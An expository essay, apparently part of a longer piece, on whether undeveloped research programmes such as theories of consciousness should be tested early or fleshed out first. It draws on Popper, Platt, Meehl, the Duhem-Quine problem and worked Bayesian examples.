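# Falsifiable predictions or fleshed-out theories: when to test a research programme and when to develop it first

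## What does it mean to test a theory, and what does it mean to develop one?

Researchers test a theory by working out what they should observe if it is true, and then checking whether they do. They develop a theory by defining its terms, connecting its claims and working out what follows from them. In a settled science, researchers alternate between the two so quickly that hardly anyone asks which should come first. The order matters more for a framework that makes large claims about the world before anyone can name an observation that would refute it. Two examples are theories of consciousness, which try to explain why some brain activity comes with experience and some does not, and embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about and act on.

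People who take such frameworks seriously disagree about what their supporters should do next. Some want evidence, because attractive hypotheses are easy to produce, while established claims are scarce and other people can build on them. A community that keeps producing hypotheses but seldom checks them isn't learning much. Others think ideas themselves are scarce. In fundamental physics, for instance, a really new idea is harder to find than another small result within the existing approach, and it may need years of work before it yields anything an experimenter could use. On this view, supporters of rival approaches would do better to spend those years developing their ideas than debating each other.

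"We are still developing it" can be an excuse. Some frameworks show no sign of heading towards a prediction, and some of their supporters go straight from having an idea to persuading other people of it. But it is too early to ask supporters of a partly developed theory for an established claim, because the theory contains nothing definite enough to establish. It is better to ask them for one fleshed-out theory in place of a dozen intuitive ideas. A fleshed-out theory has defined concepts, connected claims, and consequences that someone other than its author can derive. This asks for development, but it probably brings some testing too, since it is hard to see how anyone could flesh out a theory of the mind without reading the existing research and risking a few predictions.

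### What theories of consciousness lack

In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) surveyed consciousness research for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know which beings merit moral concern. He thought schools of thought spent too much effort arguing with each other and too little ignoring each other and following their own assumptions as far as those would go. He set no time limit for this work and did not ask the schools to produce falsifiable predictions at the end of it. He wanted more people to work this way because he otherwise saw little hope of refining anyone's view about which beings matter morally. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whose book *The Conscious Brain* he wanted more people to imitate, had expressed a similar view in a 2014 interview.

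He complains that the theories themselves explain too few features of experience, with too little precision. He counts as a feature anything people know from their own experience or from reliable reports by others, including patients with brain damage. One of his examples is the philosopher Michael Tye's theory, on which a mental state is conscious when it has "poised, abstract, nonconceptual, intentional content". A state has intentional content when it represents something, and that content is poised when it is in a position to affect beliefs and desires.

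Tye applies this to blindsight. People with blindsight deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, yet when pressed to guess whether an X or an O is there, they guess correctly. Tye argues that they do not believe their guesses, and that the information guiding a guess is not conscious because it is not poised to affect belief. Muehlhauser asks what "belief" means here, and whether other weakly held impressions count as beliefs if these guesses do not. Until Tye says what counts as a belief, a patient who felt fairly confident of a guess but still denied seeing anything would neither clearly support the theory nor clearly count against it.

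A theory can also leave out the mechanism. Muehlhauser borrows a story from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano about a boy at a magic show who, when his father asks how the trick works, answers that the magician makes it happen. Theories of consciousness tend to do something similar when they name a brain process and assert that it produces experience, without explaining how. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which Stanislas Dehaene helped to develop, a content is conscious when it is broadcast widely across the brain. Muehlhauser asks why pooling information in this way should make a brain insist that it is conscious of some things and not of others. He suggests testing the theory by explaining it to engineers who write software and make robots for a living, then asking whether they can see, at least roughly, how to spend the next few years making a robot that works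 as the theory describes, and whether the robot would report that it was conscious because it was conscious. The engineers have only the stated theory to work from, so the exercise exposes whatever its author has been filling in from intuition.

In his own plan for a better theory, experimental predictions come last. He would begin with toy programs that capture a few key ideas, then work with engineers on a larger program to control an agent in a simple virtual world. They would publish the code and explain which features of experience it accounts for. Next they would add the features it missed, drawing on their own experience and then on experiments and brain-lesion cases, and invite outsiders to object. Only then would they use the program to predict what people will report under new experimental conditions. He concedes that parts of the code might have to stay blank, in which case nobody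 could run the program, and he and the engineers would have to argue for its predictions.

This plan is not neutral. Muehlhauser, who stresses that he is not a specialist, favours illusionism, roughly the view that experience seems to have special properties which it does not really have. An illusionist wants a theory to explain why people say and believe that they are conscious. Someone who thinks experience is more than that could build the program, agree that it explains the reports, and still deny that it explains consciousness. The narrower complaint about undefined terms does not depend on illusionism and is more useful here.

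Eight years later, *Unpacking the Complexities of Consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) described a polarised field that had still not converged on any one theory. Its co-authors include Dehaene and Victor Lamme, who defend rival theories. The paper also reports an intense debate about whether the theories examine the same phenomenon. If they do not, an experiment that seems to set two of them against each other may be testing compatible claims about different things.

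### The basic terms

A cold house is enough to illustrate most of the vocabulary. Suppose its owner thinks that draughts are to blame.

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. "When the temperature outside is the same, the kitchen is colder on windy nights than on still ones" is falsifiable, because a thermometer could show the opposite. "Draughts affect the house in one way or another" is not, because it is compatible with any reading. For theories of consciousness, the comparison between prediction and observation is less direct. *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2021) describes an experimenter comparing the experience a theory predicts with an experience that has to be inferred from what the subject says or does.

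Falsifiable claims also differ in how risky they are. The owner could predict that the house will be cold in January, but it would be cold then with or without draughts. A risky prediction is stated in advance and would probably fail if the theory were false. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that only tests of this kind give a theory real support. Graziano, whom Muehlhauser quotes, uses this point to criticise integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with a system's integrated cause-effect structure. A researcher could check whether consciousness fades under anaesthesia as integration in the brain declines. Graziano says everyone already knows that it will, because most other brain functions decline at the same time. Supporters of almost any other theory would have expected the same result.

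Every theory needs further claims, called auxiliary assumptions, to yield a prediction. The owner's prediction about windy nights assumes that the thermometer works and that nobody left the oven on. These assumptions and the steps of reasoning form the derivation chain from the theory to the prediction. If the kitchen turns out no colder on windy nights, the theory may be wrong, or the error may be in any link of that chain.

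To operationalise a concept is to say which measurement or procedure stands for it. For example, a homeowner checking for draughts might hold a stick of incense beside each window and count a draught wherever the smoke bends. Someone else could dispute this choice, since air seeping slowly through the floor might chill a room without disturbing the smoke.

Muehlhauser shows how much this step can matter with a thought experiment about a simple computer game. He imagines a game character that plans its own route, has "pain" sensors that send signals to a "brain", pulls away from harmful contact and keeps a running score of its health. The character seems to meet several of the criteria by which the biologist Victoria Braithwaite argued that fish are conscious. Muehlhauser does not think it is conscious, and he expects that Braithwaite would agree. This leaves it unclear what she meant by "mental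 representation" and her other terms. Programmers would have to decide, because they have to write something definite in the code.

A research programme is a series of theories that share central claims and that their supporters revise over time. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called these central claims the "hard core", which supporters keep when a prediction fails. In the house, the central claim might be that heat escapes through air leaks. The owner seals the window, finds the kitchen just as cold, and turns to the letterbox, then the floorboards, giving up each particular theory but keeping the central claim. One failure doesn't show whether the owner is being patient or stubborn. Negro, in *(Dis)confirming Theories of Consciousness and Their Predictions*, argues that criteria drawn from Lakatos can help researchers judge how evidence counts for or against a theory of consciousness.

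### What to work on, what to believe and what to argue for

Suppose the owner lifts a floorboard because it takes ten minutes, without believing that the leak is there. The owner is pursuing the floorboard theory without accepting it. Scientists pursue a theory when they work on it because it is promising, and accept it when they believe it because it is well supported. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, take this distinction from the philosopher Larry Laudan, who listed accepting, rejecting, pursuing and entertaining as separate attitudes that scientists take towards theories. They also quote the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who says that people pursue a hypothesis when they state it as precisely as possible, relate it to other hypotheses, apply it to new areas, draw out its consequences and test them. They don't have to take a stand on whether it is true or even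 probable.

Achinstein's list includes testing, so the choice between developing a theory and testing it is mostly about which to do first when pursuing it. Deciding to develop the theory first doesn't give anyone a reason to believe it in the meantime.

Deciding whether to pursue a theory involves different considerations from deciding whether to believe it, and the resources required matter a great deal. Duerr and Fischer start from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who observed that there is an overwhelming number of hypotheses and that verifying each one takes time, energy and money. Researchers therefore have to weigh what they might learn against what the work would require. They can use analogies and rules of thumb that would be poor grounds for belief, and they can work on models they know are false. Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated,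 for example, deliberately and grossly distorts real cities but is still widely thought worth exploring. Two incompatible theories may also both deserve work at the same time, even though nobody can consistently believe both.

The two attitudes aren't completely separate, because an early empirical success is both some evidence for a theory and a good reason to put more work into it. Perhaps that is why they are so easy to confuse. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, points out that "theory choice" is ambiguous in several ways, including what it means for a scientist to choose a theory. Two scientists who seem to disagree about how successful a theory has been may instead disagree about whether it is worth working on.

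What a person believes does not determine what they should argue for in public. Dang and Bright (2021) defend the claim in their title, *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*. They compare the main results of scientific papers with ordinary assertions, which people usually expect a speaker to believe and have grounds for. They use the early twentieth-century work of the physicist William H. Bragg to argue that successful science has broken these norms.

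If they are right, a researcher may properly publish a conjecture long before accepting it. This applies only to results in research papers, whose readers are mostly colleagues able to criticise and develop them. Urging a wider audience to believe an undeveloped framework, or to act on it, needs a separate defence. Readers also carry some of the responsibility, since a short speculative essay does no harm to someone who treats it as a hypothesis rather than a finding.

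Much of the original disagreement goes away once we separate what to believe from what to work on. People who ask for evidence mainly want others not to believe a theory yet, which is compatible with thinking it deserves more work, the main point of those who ask for time. A researcher can agree with both, spend ten years on a framework, give it a modest chance of being true, and publish the unfinished pieces with their gaps marked. A patient theorist can also share the worry about people who rush from an idea to persuasion and still spend those ten years, because the worry is about public argument.

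The two sides still disagree about testing. People who want early evidence suspect that a theory developed without any tests soon goes wrong, because the theorist can't tell which elaborations are mistaken. Those who want time to develop the theory first reply that a premature test mostly measures the guesses someone had to make to run it. The two sides also disagree about when to debate outsiders. Under Muehlhauser's plan, outsiders raise their objections before the first new experiment, so even a theorist who ignores rival schools for years would need critics well before having any results.

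## Why demand predictions early?

People who want early tests give several arguments for them. Some are about what we are justified in believing, and others are about how theorists go wrong without tests. They don't all require an experiment at the same stage.

### Theories that fit everything

Popper began to distrust untestable theories as a young man in Vienna. In *Science*, a lecture about his own work, Popper (1957) recalls that in 1919 he described a child's case to Alfred Adler, a psychologist who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. The case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory, but Adler explained it easily without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold.

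Popper then imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save a child. Adler could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue. Freud's theory could explain both just as easily. Popper couldn't think of any human behaviour that either theory failed to fit. Admirers thought this was the theories' great strength, but Popper came to think it was their weakness, because anyone who looks for confirmations of such a theory will find them whether or not it is true.

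He contrasted these theories with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that the sun bends passing starlight. In 1919 Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse to check for an apparent shift in their positions. Popper thought a clear absence of any shift would have refuted the theory. He concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and that the more it rules out, the better it is. He also wanted supporters to agree beforehand which observations would refute their theory.

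Hardly any theory forbids much when someone first thinks of it. Popper thought that even an untestable theory could be meaningful and important, though its supporters couldn't claim that evidence backed it. He thought that nearly all scientific theories had grown out of myths, and gave the example of the ancient Greek philosopher Empedocles, who had a theory of evolution by trial and error. He also expected that much of what Freud and Adler said might one day belong to a testable psychology. The biophysicist John Platt cites Popper in *Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) but takes a harsher view, saying that unfalsifiable hypotheses "do not say anything".

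### What a success is worth

Popper also denied that evidence can make a theory probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) points out that this is hard to reconcile with his advice to tentatively accept theories that survive testing. Even if we reject his denial, probability theory gives a reason to value risky predictions.

Suppose someone gives a theory a 0.1 chance of being true, and the theory gives some experimental result a 0.9 chance. How much a success should raise their confidence depends on how likely the result would be if the theory were false. Imagine 1,000 theories like this one, of which 100 are true. The predicted result turns up for 90 of the true ones. If it also turns up for 5% of the 900 false ones, that adds 45 successes, so 90 of the 135 successful theories are true. If it turns up for half of the false ones, that adds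 450, and only 90 of 540 are true. The same calculation gives the probability after a failure:

| Chance of the result if the theory is false | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the experiment is worthless because the result is equally likely either way. In the first two rows, a failure does about the same damage, but a success in the riskier test is worth far more.

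If the theory is so loosely stated that it gives the result a chance of only 0.5 instead of 0.9, and the result has a 0.5 chance anyway, belief stays at 0.1 whatever happens. Adler's theory was in this position. In Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues*, a character called Thag gives a probability of 1 to something going up and also to its going down. The probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other can't add up to more than 1, and another character catches the mistake only because Thag stated both numbers in advance. Someone who says after each event that Adler's theory had made it almost certain is making the same mistake, but nobody can check it because the probabilities weren't stated beforehand.

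It is much harder to say where the 0.05 comes from, because "if the theory is false" covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. Popper's own example shows the difficulty. He admits in a footnote that classical physics could yield about half of the bending of light that Einstein predicted, if light behaves like a stream of projectiles. Some bending was therefore less surprising than his main text suggests, and much of the risk lay in the exact amount, 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree).

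In practice, people can judge how risky a prediction is by asking what the best available rival theory would lead them to expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alan Musgrave counts a prediction as novel if that rival doesn't also imply it. A rough estimate of the prediction's probability under the rival is often enough, since 0.05 and 0.5 lead to such different conclusions. But if the rivals are as vague as the theory itself, nobody can work out what they imply or tell how risky the theory's predictions are.

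### Excluding the alternatives

In the method Platt called "strong inference", a researcher lists alternative hypotheses, devises an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, and carries it out carefully enough to get a clean result. The researcher then divides the surviving hypotheses into narrower ones and repeats the process. Platt compared this to climbing a tree, with an experiment at each fork to decide which branch to take. He also recommended asking what experiment could disprove a given theory and what hypothesis a given experiment could disprove.

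One of his examples is benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms. Chemists wanted to know whether the bonds around the ring alternate between two kinds or are all equivalent. There should be five versions of benzene with two of its hydrogen atoms replaced if the bonds alternate, but only three if they are equivalent. Chemists found three, which settled the question about 50 years before X-rays could confirm the structure.

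Platt believed that regular use of this method was the main reason molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing so much faster than other fields. His evidence for this is thin. O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, object that he never showed that successful sciences use the method more often than unsuccessful ones. They add that closer histories of some of his cases don't show anyone using it, and that other important advances came from different methods. The causation could also run the other way, since researchers need definite theories before they can do experiments to decide between them. Platt himself allows that the nature of the fields played a part. For example, accelerators cost so much to run that physicists had to debate their experiments in advance.

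The method could still be good even if Platt was wrong about its history. The biologist Douglas Fudge gives Platt's paper to every new member of his lab. In *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference*, he says that practising this kind of reasoning daily helped him with hard problems as a student. That is one scientist's testimony, but it doesn't depend on what happened in molecular biology.

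O'Donohue and Buchanan also make two logical objections to Platt's method. Nobody can list every possible hypothesis, and no experiment strictly refutes one, because the fault may lie in an auxiliary assumption. The second objection goes back to the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem. Weber replies in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments* that Duhem's argument works only if scientists can use only deduction. If they can also reason inductively, a properly controlled experiment can give them sufficient reason to prefer one hypothesis in a group. This defends a more modest version of Platt's method, in which an experiment picks out the best hypothesis on a list that may not include the true one.

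Platt's own stories also show how much work comes before the experiment. At a 1958 conference, the physicist Leo Szilard urged biologists to stop experimenting for a while and think about how cells could possibly make proteins. He reckoned there were only about five ways, and that a few experiments would then distinguish them. In another story, after two theorists asked whether certain particle reactions really conserve mirror symmetry, one team thought of a test over supper and had its answer by four in the morning. The phenomenon had been there all along, but nobody had stated the alternatives. Strong inference is a fast way to choose between definite hypotheses, but researchers in a field without any have to develop some first.

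### Vagueness the author cannot see

Platt tells a story, possibly apocryphal, about a chemistry professor who explains to a class why a certain bond is longer in one compound than in another. A student points out that, according to the table, it is shorter. The professor says that this is easy to understand too, and cites a different property of the bond. The professor needn't have been dishonest, since both properties might affect the length. But only someone who had to predict the length would notice that the theory didn't determine which effect was stronger.

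Fudge tries to catch this early in his teaching. He tells students to list what each hypothesis predicts, not what they themselves predict, because a student's guess may have nothing to do with the hypothesis. He then has them ask whether the hypothesis could still hold if the prediction turned out false. If it could, the prediction is probably not worth testing.

Asking for predictions early matters most for theories stated in words. Arbital calls a theory formal when anyone could put it into a computer and get the same probabilities out. Asking for a formal theory's predictions in advance is less important, since its author can't quietly change them later. With an informal theory, its supporters' advance commitments may be the only thing that fixes what it implies. But informal theories are also the hardest to get predictions from.

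Other kinds of criticism can also expose vagueness, without anyone running an experiment. In *ricraz's shortform*, a running series of posts on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Richard Ngo complains that "shard theory", a proposal about how neural networks come to have goals, is not a theory or even a hypothesis. A commenter who liked the proposal better still pointed out that it does not explain how simple rules, such as going to a diamond when one is nearby, turn into competing parts that negotiate like rational agents.

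But a reader will notice a missing step only if they think to look in the right place. Someone who tries to derive a prediction has to go through every step and will get stuck at the missing one. Muehlhauser's proposal to explain a theory of consciousness to engineers works in much the same way. Both expose the gap before anyone has collected any data, so this argument favours trying to derive predictions early, even if nobody can test them for years.

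### Growing attached

Another LessWrong contributor suggested that the forum's best ideas left plenty of room for people to fill in details. Ngo expected this to mean believers "continuing to build their castle in the sky", when someone ought to be analysing why the idea might be wrong. He suspected that people on the forum accepted ideas before anyone had explored them in depth, which left little incentive to do so.

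In 1897 the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, whom Platt quotes at length, described how people who think of an original explanation grow fond of it, as a parent does of a child. Without noticing, they begin to force the theory and the facts to fit each other. Every detail they add then seems to support the theory. Neither Chamberlin nor Ngo measured how often this happens, but anyone who has long defended an idea of their own will probably recognise it.

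Attachment to a theory can also be useful. *Lecture 2. Testing of theories (2012)*, printed in *New Zealand Science Review*, gives the example of the theory that light is a stream of particles. Diffraction experiments refuted it, but part of it came back as the theory of photons. Theories are rarely entirely wrong, so someone reluctant to give one up may save the valuable part. According to the lecture, people who produce a theory generally want to verify it and leave the testing to others.

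That works if others are willing to do the testing and have been told enough to do it. A small school that writes mainly for its own members may have nobody like that. Testing a theory also doesn't rid people of their attachment to it. In Popper's account, some of Marx's early predictions about the coming revolution were testable and failed, and his followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make the two agree. Popper therefore wanted the criteria for refutation settled before the test.

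Other remedies don't need a finished theory. Chamberlin advised researchers to work with several hypotheses at once to avoid becoming devoted to one. When someone objected that any search for truth needs a stage for half-formed thoughts, Ngo replied that he would expect that stage to produce literature reviews, lists of open problems and attempts to question basic assumptions. None of these is an experiment, and Ngo complained that he wasn't seeing much of them.

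### Does it matter which came first?

All this assumes that a successful prediction counts for more than an explanation fitted to known facts, which philosophers call an accommodation. William Whewell and John Stuart Mill disagreed about this in the nineteenth century. Whewell thought a theory that correctly predicts something surprising can't have done so by luck, while Mill thought such successes impressed only the ignorant.

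A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher makes Whewell's view look obvious. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the jumbled sequence of results, and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 outcomes before anyone tosses the coin, and gets the first 99 right. Almost anyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so this person is far more likely to have some reliable method than to have guessed.

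In Marc Lange's variant of Maher's example, the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, and the two people seem about equally trustworthy because anyone can see the pattern. In Maher's version, the successful predictions were evidence of a pattern nobody else could see. This suggests that the timing of a prediction matters because of what it reveals about the method behind it, and would matter less if people could inspect that method directly.

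The timing of a prediction might reveal several things about a theory. Peter Lipton worried about fudging. A scientist who already knows the answer has a motive to force the theory to produce it, as chemists did when they proposed that phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, had negative weight. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, worry about theories that match the accidental quirks of a set of data as well as the real pattern. They suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit known data, is a defective method only when researchers don't guard against overfitting.

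Deborah Mayo gives an example in which accommodation is harmless. A teacher works out the average of a class's test scores. The claim about the average comes entirely from the data, yet it is as well supported as a claim can be, because a false average would not have matched the scores. By contrast, suppose a study looks for links between dozens of infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, and dozens of later traits. Some strong correlations will probably turn up by chance. Like the teacher's average, a claim about one of these links would come from the data, but it could easily fit the data and still be false.

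John Worrall looks instead at how much of a theory someone had to adjust to fit the evidence. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. The wave theory with that wavelength fits the bands, but this doesn't support the basic idea that light is a wave, since the physicists chose the wavelength to make it fit. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern in a different experiment, the basic idea does gain support. On this view, old evidence can be excellent evidence. Astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit before Einstein's theory explained it, but he hadn't used it to build the theory.

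Worrall also argues that scientists didn't give special weight to a famous prediction of Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory, the white spot at the centre of a disc's shadow. They paid more attention to the theory's account of diffraction patterns they had known about for years. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, replies that outsiders often can't tell how a theorist arrived at a theory, but they can at least be sure that nobody adjusted it to fit a result nobody had yet seen.

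Schindler also asked 492 scientists and 86 philosophers whether predicted or known phenomena are better evidence for a theory. The same share of natural scientists and philosophers, 54.7%, chose new phenomena that the theory correctly predicts, but only 36.4% of social scientists did. The largest group of social scientists, 42.5%, said the two count equally. A survey can't establish who is right, but the working scientists were nearly as divided as the philosophers.

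Most modern accounts treat timing as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or a lack of fudging. Roger White, an exception, argues that prediction would keep some of its advantage even for someone who had all the available evidence, because nobody can fully check how reliable their own reasoning is. Either way, known facts can support a theory that leaves its author little room to adjust it. An undeveloped theory usually leaves a lot of room, so fitting the known facts gives it little support, and a successful prediction would give it much more.

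### How early?

Anyone who wants others to believe a theory on the evidence must eventually make predictions that could prove it wrong, but these arguments don't establish when. More than two thousand years passed between Empedocles and a testable theory of evolution, and Popper didn't hold the delay against the idea. Platt's method requires hypotheses definite enough to rule out, and the probability calculation requires the likelihood of the result if the theory is true, which an unfinished theory may not provide. Only the argument about attachment implies that delay is itself harmful, because supporters may grow fonder of a mistaken idea the longer they work on it. They can guard against that by listing rival explanations and asking critics to look for gaps, long before they have anything to test.

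## What does a failed prediction show when the theory is unfinished?

What theorists should conclude from a failed early prediction depends on everything else they assumed in making it. If a homeowner blames draughts for a cold house but finds the kitchen no colder on windy nights, they know to check whether heat from the oven hid the effect. Someone with an unfinished theory of the mind often doesn't know what else could have affected the result.

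### Which assumption was wrong?

A failed prediction shows that the theory and its auxiliary assumptions can't all be true, but logic alone can't show which of them is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine.

Even a simple test involves several assumptions. To test whether intelligence predicts social class, for example, a researcher might measure intelligence by scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and class by occupation. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2020) point out in *A Falsificationist Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses in Social and Behavioral Sciences* that the researcher is also testing whether the SAT measures intelligence and whether occupation measures class, but gets a single answer to all three questions.

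Duhem's own example was an experiment on light. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. The physicist Léon Foucault found that light is slower in water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Duhem argued that this result refuted a whole system of optics, and that the idea of particles was only one part of that system. He thought physicists who cared enough could have built another particle theory to fit the result.

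Astronomers faced the same choice twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus wasn't following the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, so John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree away. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, by about 41 arcseconds a century, and Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and Le Verrier died believing in it, but it didn't exist (Gershman, 2019). Einstein's theory of gravitation later gave a figure of 42.89 arcseconds, which Gillies (1995) notes in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* is well within the margin of error. The two failed predictions had looked similar, but only the first was due to a wrong auxiliary assumption, while the second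 was due to Newton's theory itself.

Gillies thinks some claims are close enough to observation to be refuted directly. Astronomers could refute Kepler's first law, for example, by observing a planet at many points that don't lie on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton's first law of motion can't be refuted this way, because anyone can explain an apparent exception by supposing that an unnoticed force is acting. Theories about what makes a brain state conscious are more like Newton's law than Kepler's.

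Quine extended the problem from physics to all beliefs. He argued that someone determined to believe there are brick houses on Elm Street could keep that belief whatever they saw there, if necessary by deciding that they were hallucinating. Larry Laudan replied that people can protect a belief this way, but nobody has shown that doing so is always reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this reply too quick, since Quine thought our standards of reasonableness were open to revision too. Scientists don't have to settle that dispute, but they still have to decide what to blame for a failed prediction.

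Duhem thought scientists had to rely on "good sense" to decide when to give up a theory. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had defended the particle theory of light for years by adjusting its auxiliary assumptions, gave it up after Foucault's experiment, although logic didn't force him to. But good sense isn't very dependable. Duhem had written that even Newton's law of gravity was provisional, yet Gillies reports that he rejected Einstein's theory of relativity in a 1915 wartime booklet as a product of the German mind.

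### Meehl's derivation chain

The psychologist Paul Meehl thought the problem was especially bad in what he called "soft" psychology, which includes clinical, personality and social psychology. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990), he describes reading a review of the evidence on an old friend's theory of personality. The evidence was plentiful and the reviewer seemed fair, but Meehl couldn't tell whether the theory was refuted, well supported or somewhere in between. His colleagues said they often had the same experience. He had already complained in *Sir Karl, Sir Ronald, and the Slow Progress of Soft Psychology* (1978) that researchers usually neither refute such theories nor establish them, but eventually lose interest.

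To explain this, he set out what a psychologist needs, besides the theory, to derive a prediction: auxiliary theories about the instruments and the mind, and a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") clause, the assumption that nothing else is systematically pushing the result the other way. The psychologist also has to trust that the experimenters did what they said they did. A derivation chain is loose if some of its steps rest on unstated common sense, such as the everyday meaning of a word for a personality trait. The looser the chain, the less a failed prediction counts against the theory.

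Meehl gives the example of a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. An experimenter tries to make some students anxious by telling them, falsely, that they got an F in an exam. The students then make up stories, which the experimenter scores for a desire to be with other people. The experiment works only if the bad news makes students anxious and the stories reveal what they want. Meehl thought both assumptions were arguably as doubtful as the theory. A student who usually gets As might be angry with whoever marked the exam, and one who often fails might hardly care. If anger makes some students' stories less friendly, the prediction could fail even if the theory is true.

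A prediction can also fail because the study is too small. Suppose the theory and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, but the study has only a 60% chance of detecting the effect. Four out of ten such studies will count against a true theory. Meehl compares this to a chemist who tests for acids with paper drawn from a jar in which 40% of the slips give the wrong answer. Meehl finds such small studies hard to excuse because psychologists can fix the problem by testing more people.

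Other faults make false theories look good. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken analysed a 1966 survey of 57,000 high-school students in Minnesota, on topics such as birth order, religion and whether they liked school. Among 15 of the survey's variables, all 105 pairs showed a statistically significant relationship. Meehl called this background of real but irrelevant correlations the "crud factor". He imagined a psychologist who picks a theory and two variables at random, then guesses whether the correlation will be positive or negative. With an average correlation of 0.3 and a typical sample size, about one in three of these meaningless predictions would succeed.

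In a very large sample, nearly every correlation would be significant, so a psychologist who predicted only the direction of a correlation would be right about half the time. Better data therefore make this kind of prediction more likely to pass. In physics, better data usually make a test harder to pass, because a physicist predicts a number and more precise measurements are more likely to show if it is wrong.

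Meehl lists ten such faults. About half make good theories look bad and the others mostly make bad theories look good, and nobody knows how large each one's effect is in a given study. He concluded that counting a theory's successes and failures shows almost nothing about whether it is true. He meant this to apply to weak theories that predict only that two things are related, and mainly to studies that observe differences between people without creating them. His account of the derivation chain applies much more widely.

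### How far should belief move?

Some invented numbers show how much the auxiliary assumptions matter. Suppose a researcher gives a theory a 0.5 chance of being true. The predicted result has a 0.95 chance of occurring if the theory and its auxiliary assumptions are all true. Otherwise it has a 0.5 chance, the same as correctly guessing the direction of a correlation in a very large sample.

If the auxiliary assumptions hold with probability 0.9, a true theory's prediction fails with probability 1 − (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.095. A false theory's prediction fails with probability 0.5. The researcher started out thinking the theory equally likely to be true or false, so after a failure their belief in it should fall from 0.5 to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.5), or about 0.16. If the auxiliary assumptions hold with probability only 0.3, a true theory's prediction fails with probability 0.365, and the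 researcher's belief should fall only to about 0.42.

| Chance that all the auxiliary assumptions hold | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The middle row applies when the researcher relies on five independent assumptions that are each 80% likely. Most people would be fairly comfortable with any one of them, but the chance that all five hold is only 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The figure will be higher if the assumptions tend to be true or false together, perhaps because a careful laboratory gets most things right.

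Doubtful assumptions weaken the evidence from a successful prediction as well as from a failed one. In the last row, neither result should much change anyone's confidence in the theory.

These numbers don't settle the Duhem-Quine problem, because someone still has to estimate how likely the auxiliary assumptions are. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard way of using probabilities to divide blame begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and proposes a different one. In practice, a critic who trusts the measurements may give the auxiliary assumptions a probability of 0.9, while a supporter who doesn't may give them 0.3. Both can calculate correctly and still disagree about what the failure showed, but their disagreement is now about the measurements, which they may be able to check.

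### The case for waiting

Meehl's argument became more pressing after psychologists found that many of their published results didn't replicate. Reformers asked researchers to preregister their predictions, test more people and state their hypotheses more precisely. In *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses*, Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues (2020) supported these reforms, which they thought had exposed a deeper problem. Researchers filling in the preregistration forms often had no good basis for their answers. To decide how many people to test, for instance, they needed to know how large an effect the theory predicted. Many used a conventional "medium" effect or whatever their software suggested, so they were testing the theory against an arbitrary number and the result was arbitrary too.

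A failed prediction can be hard to interpret when one term covers different concepts. Social psychologists borrowed "priming" from cognitive psychology, where its effects lasted for seconds, and used it for effects that supposedly lasted for months. It then isn't clear which theory a failed test counts against. The same problem can arise when researchers use different measures. Asking people how much they like taking risks may not capture the same thing as watching what they do in a risky task, so a failure with one measure may not count against a theory about what the other measures.

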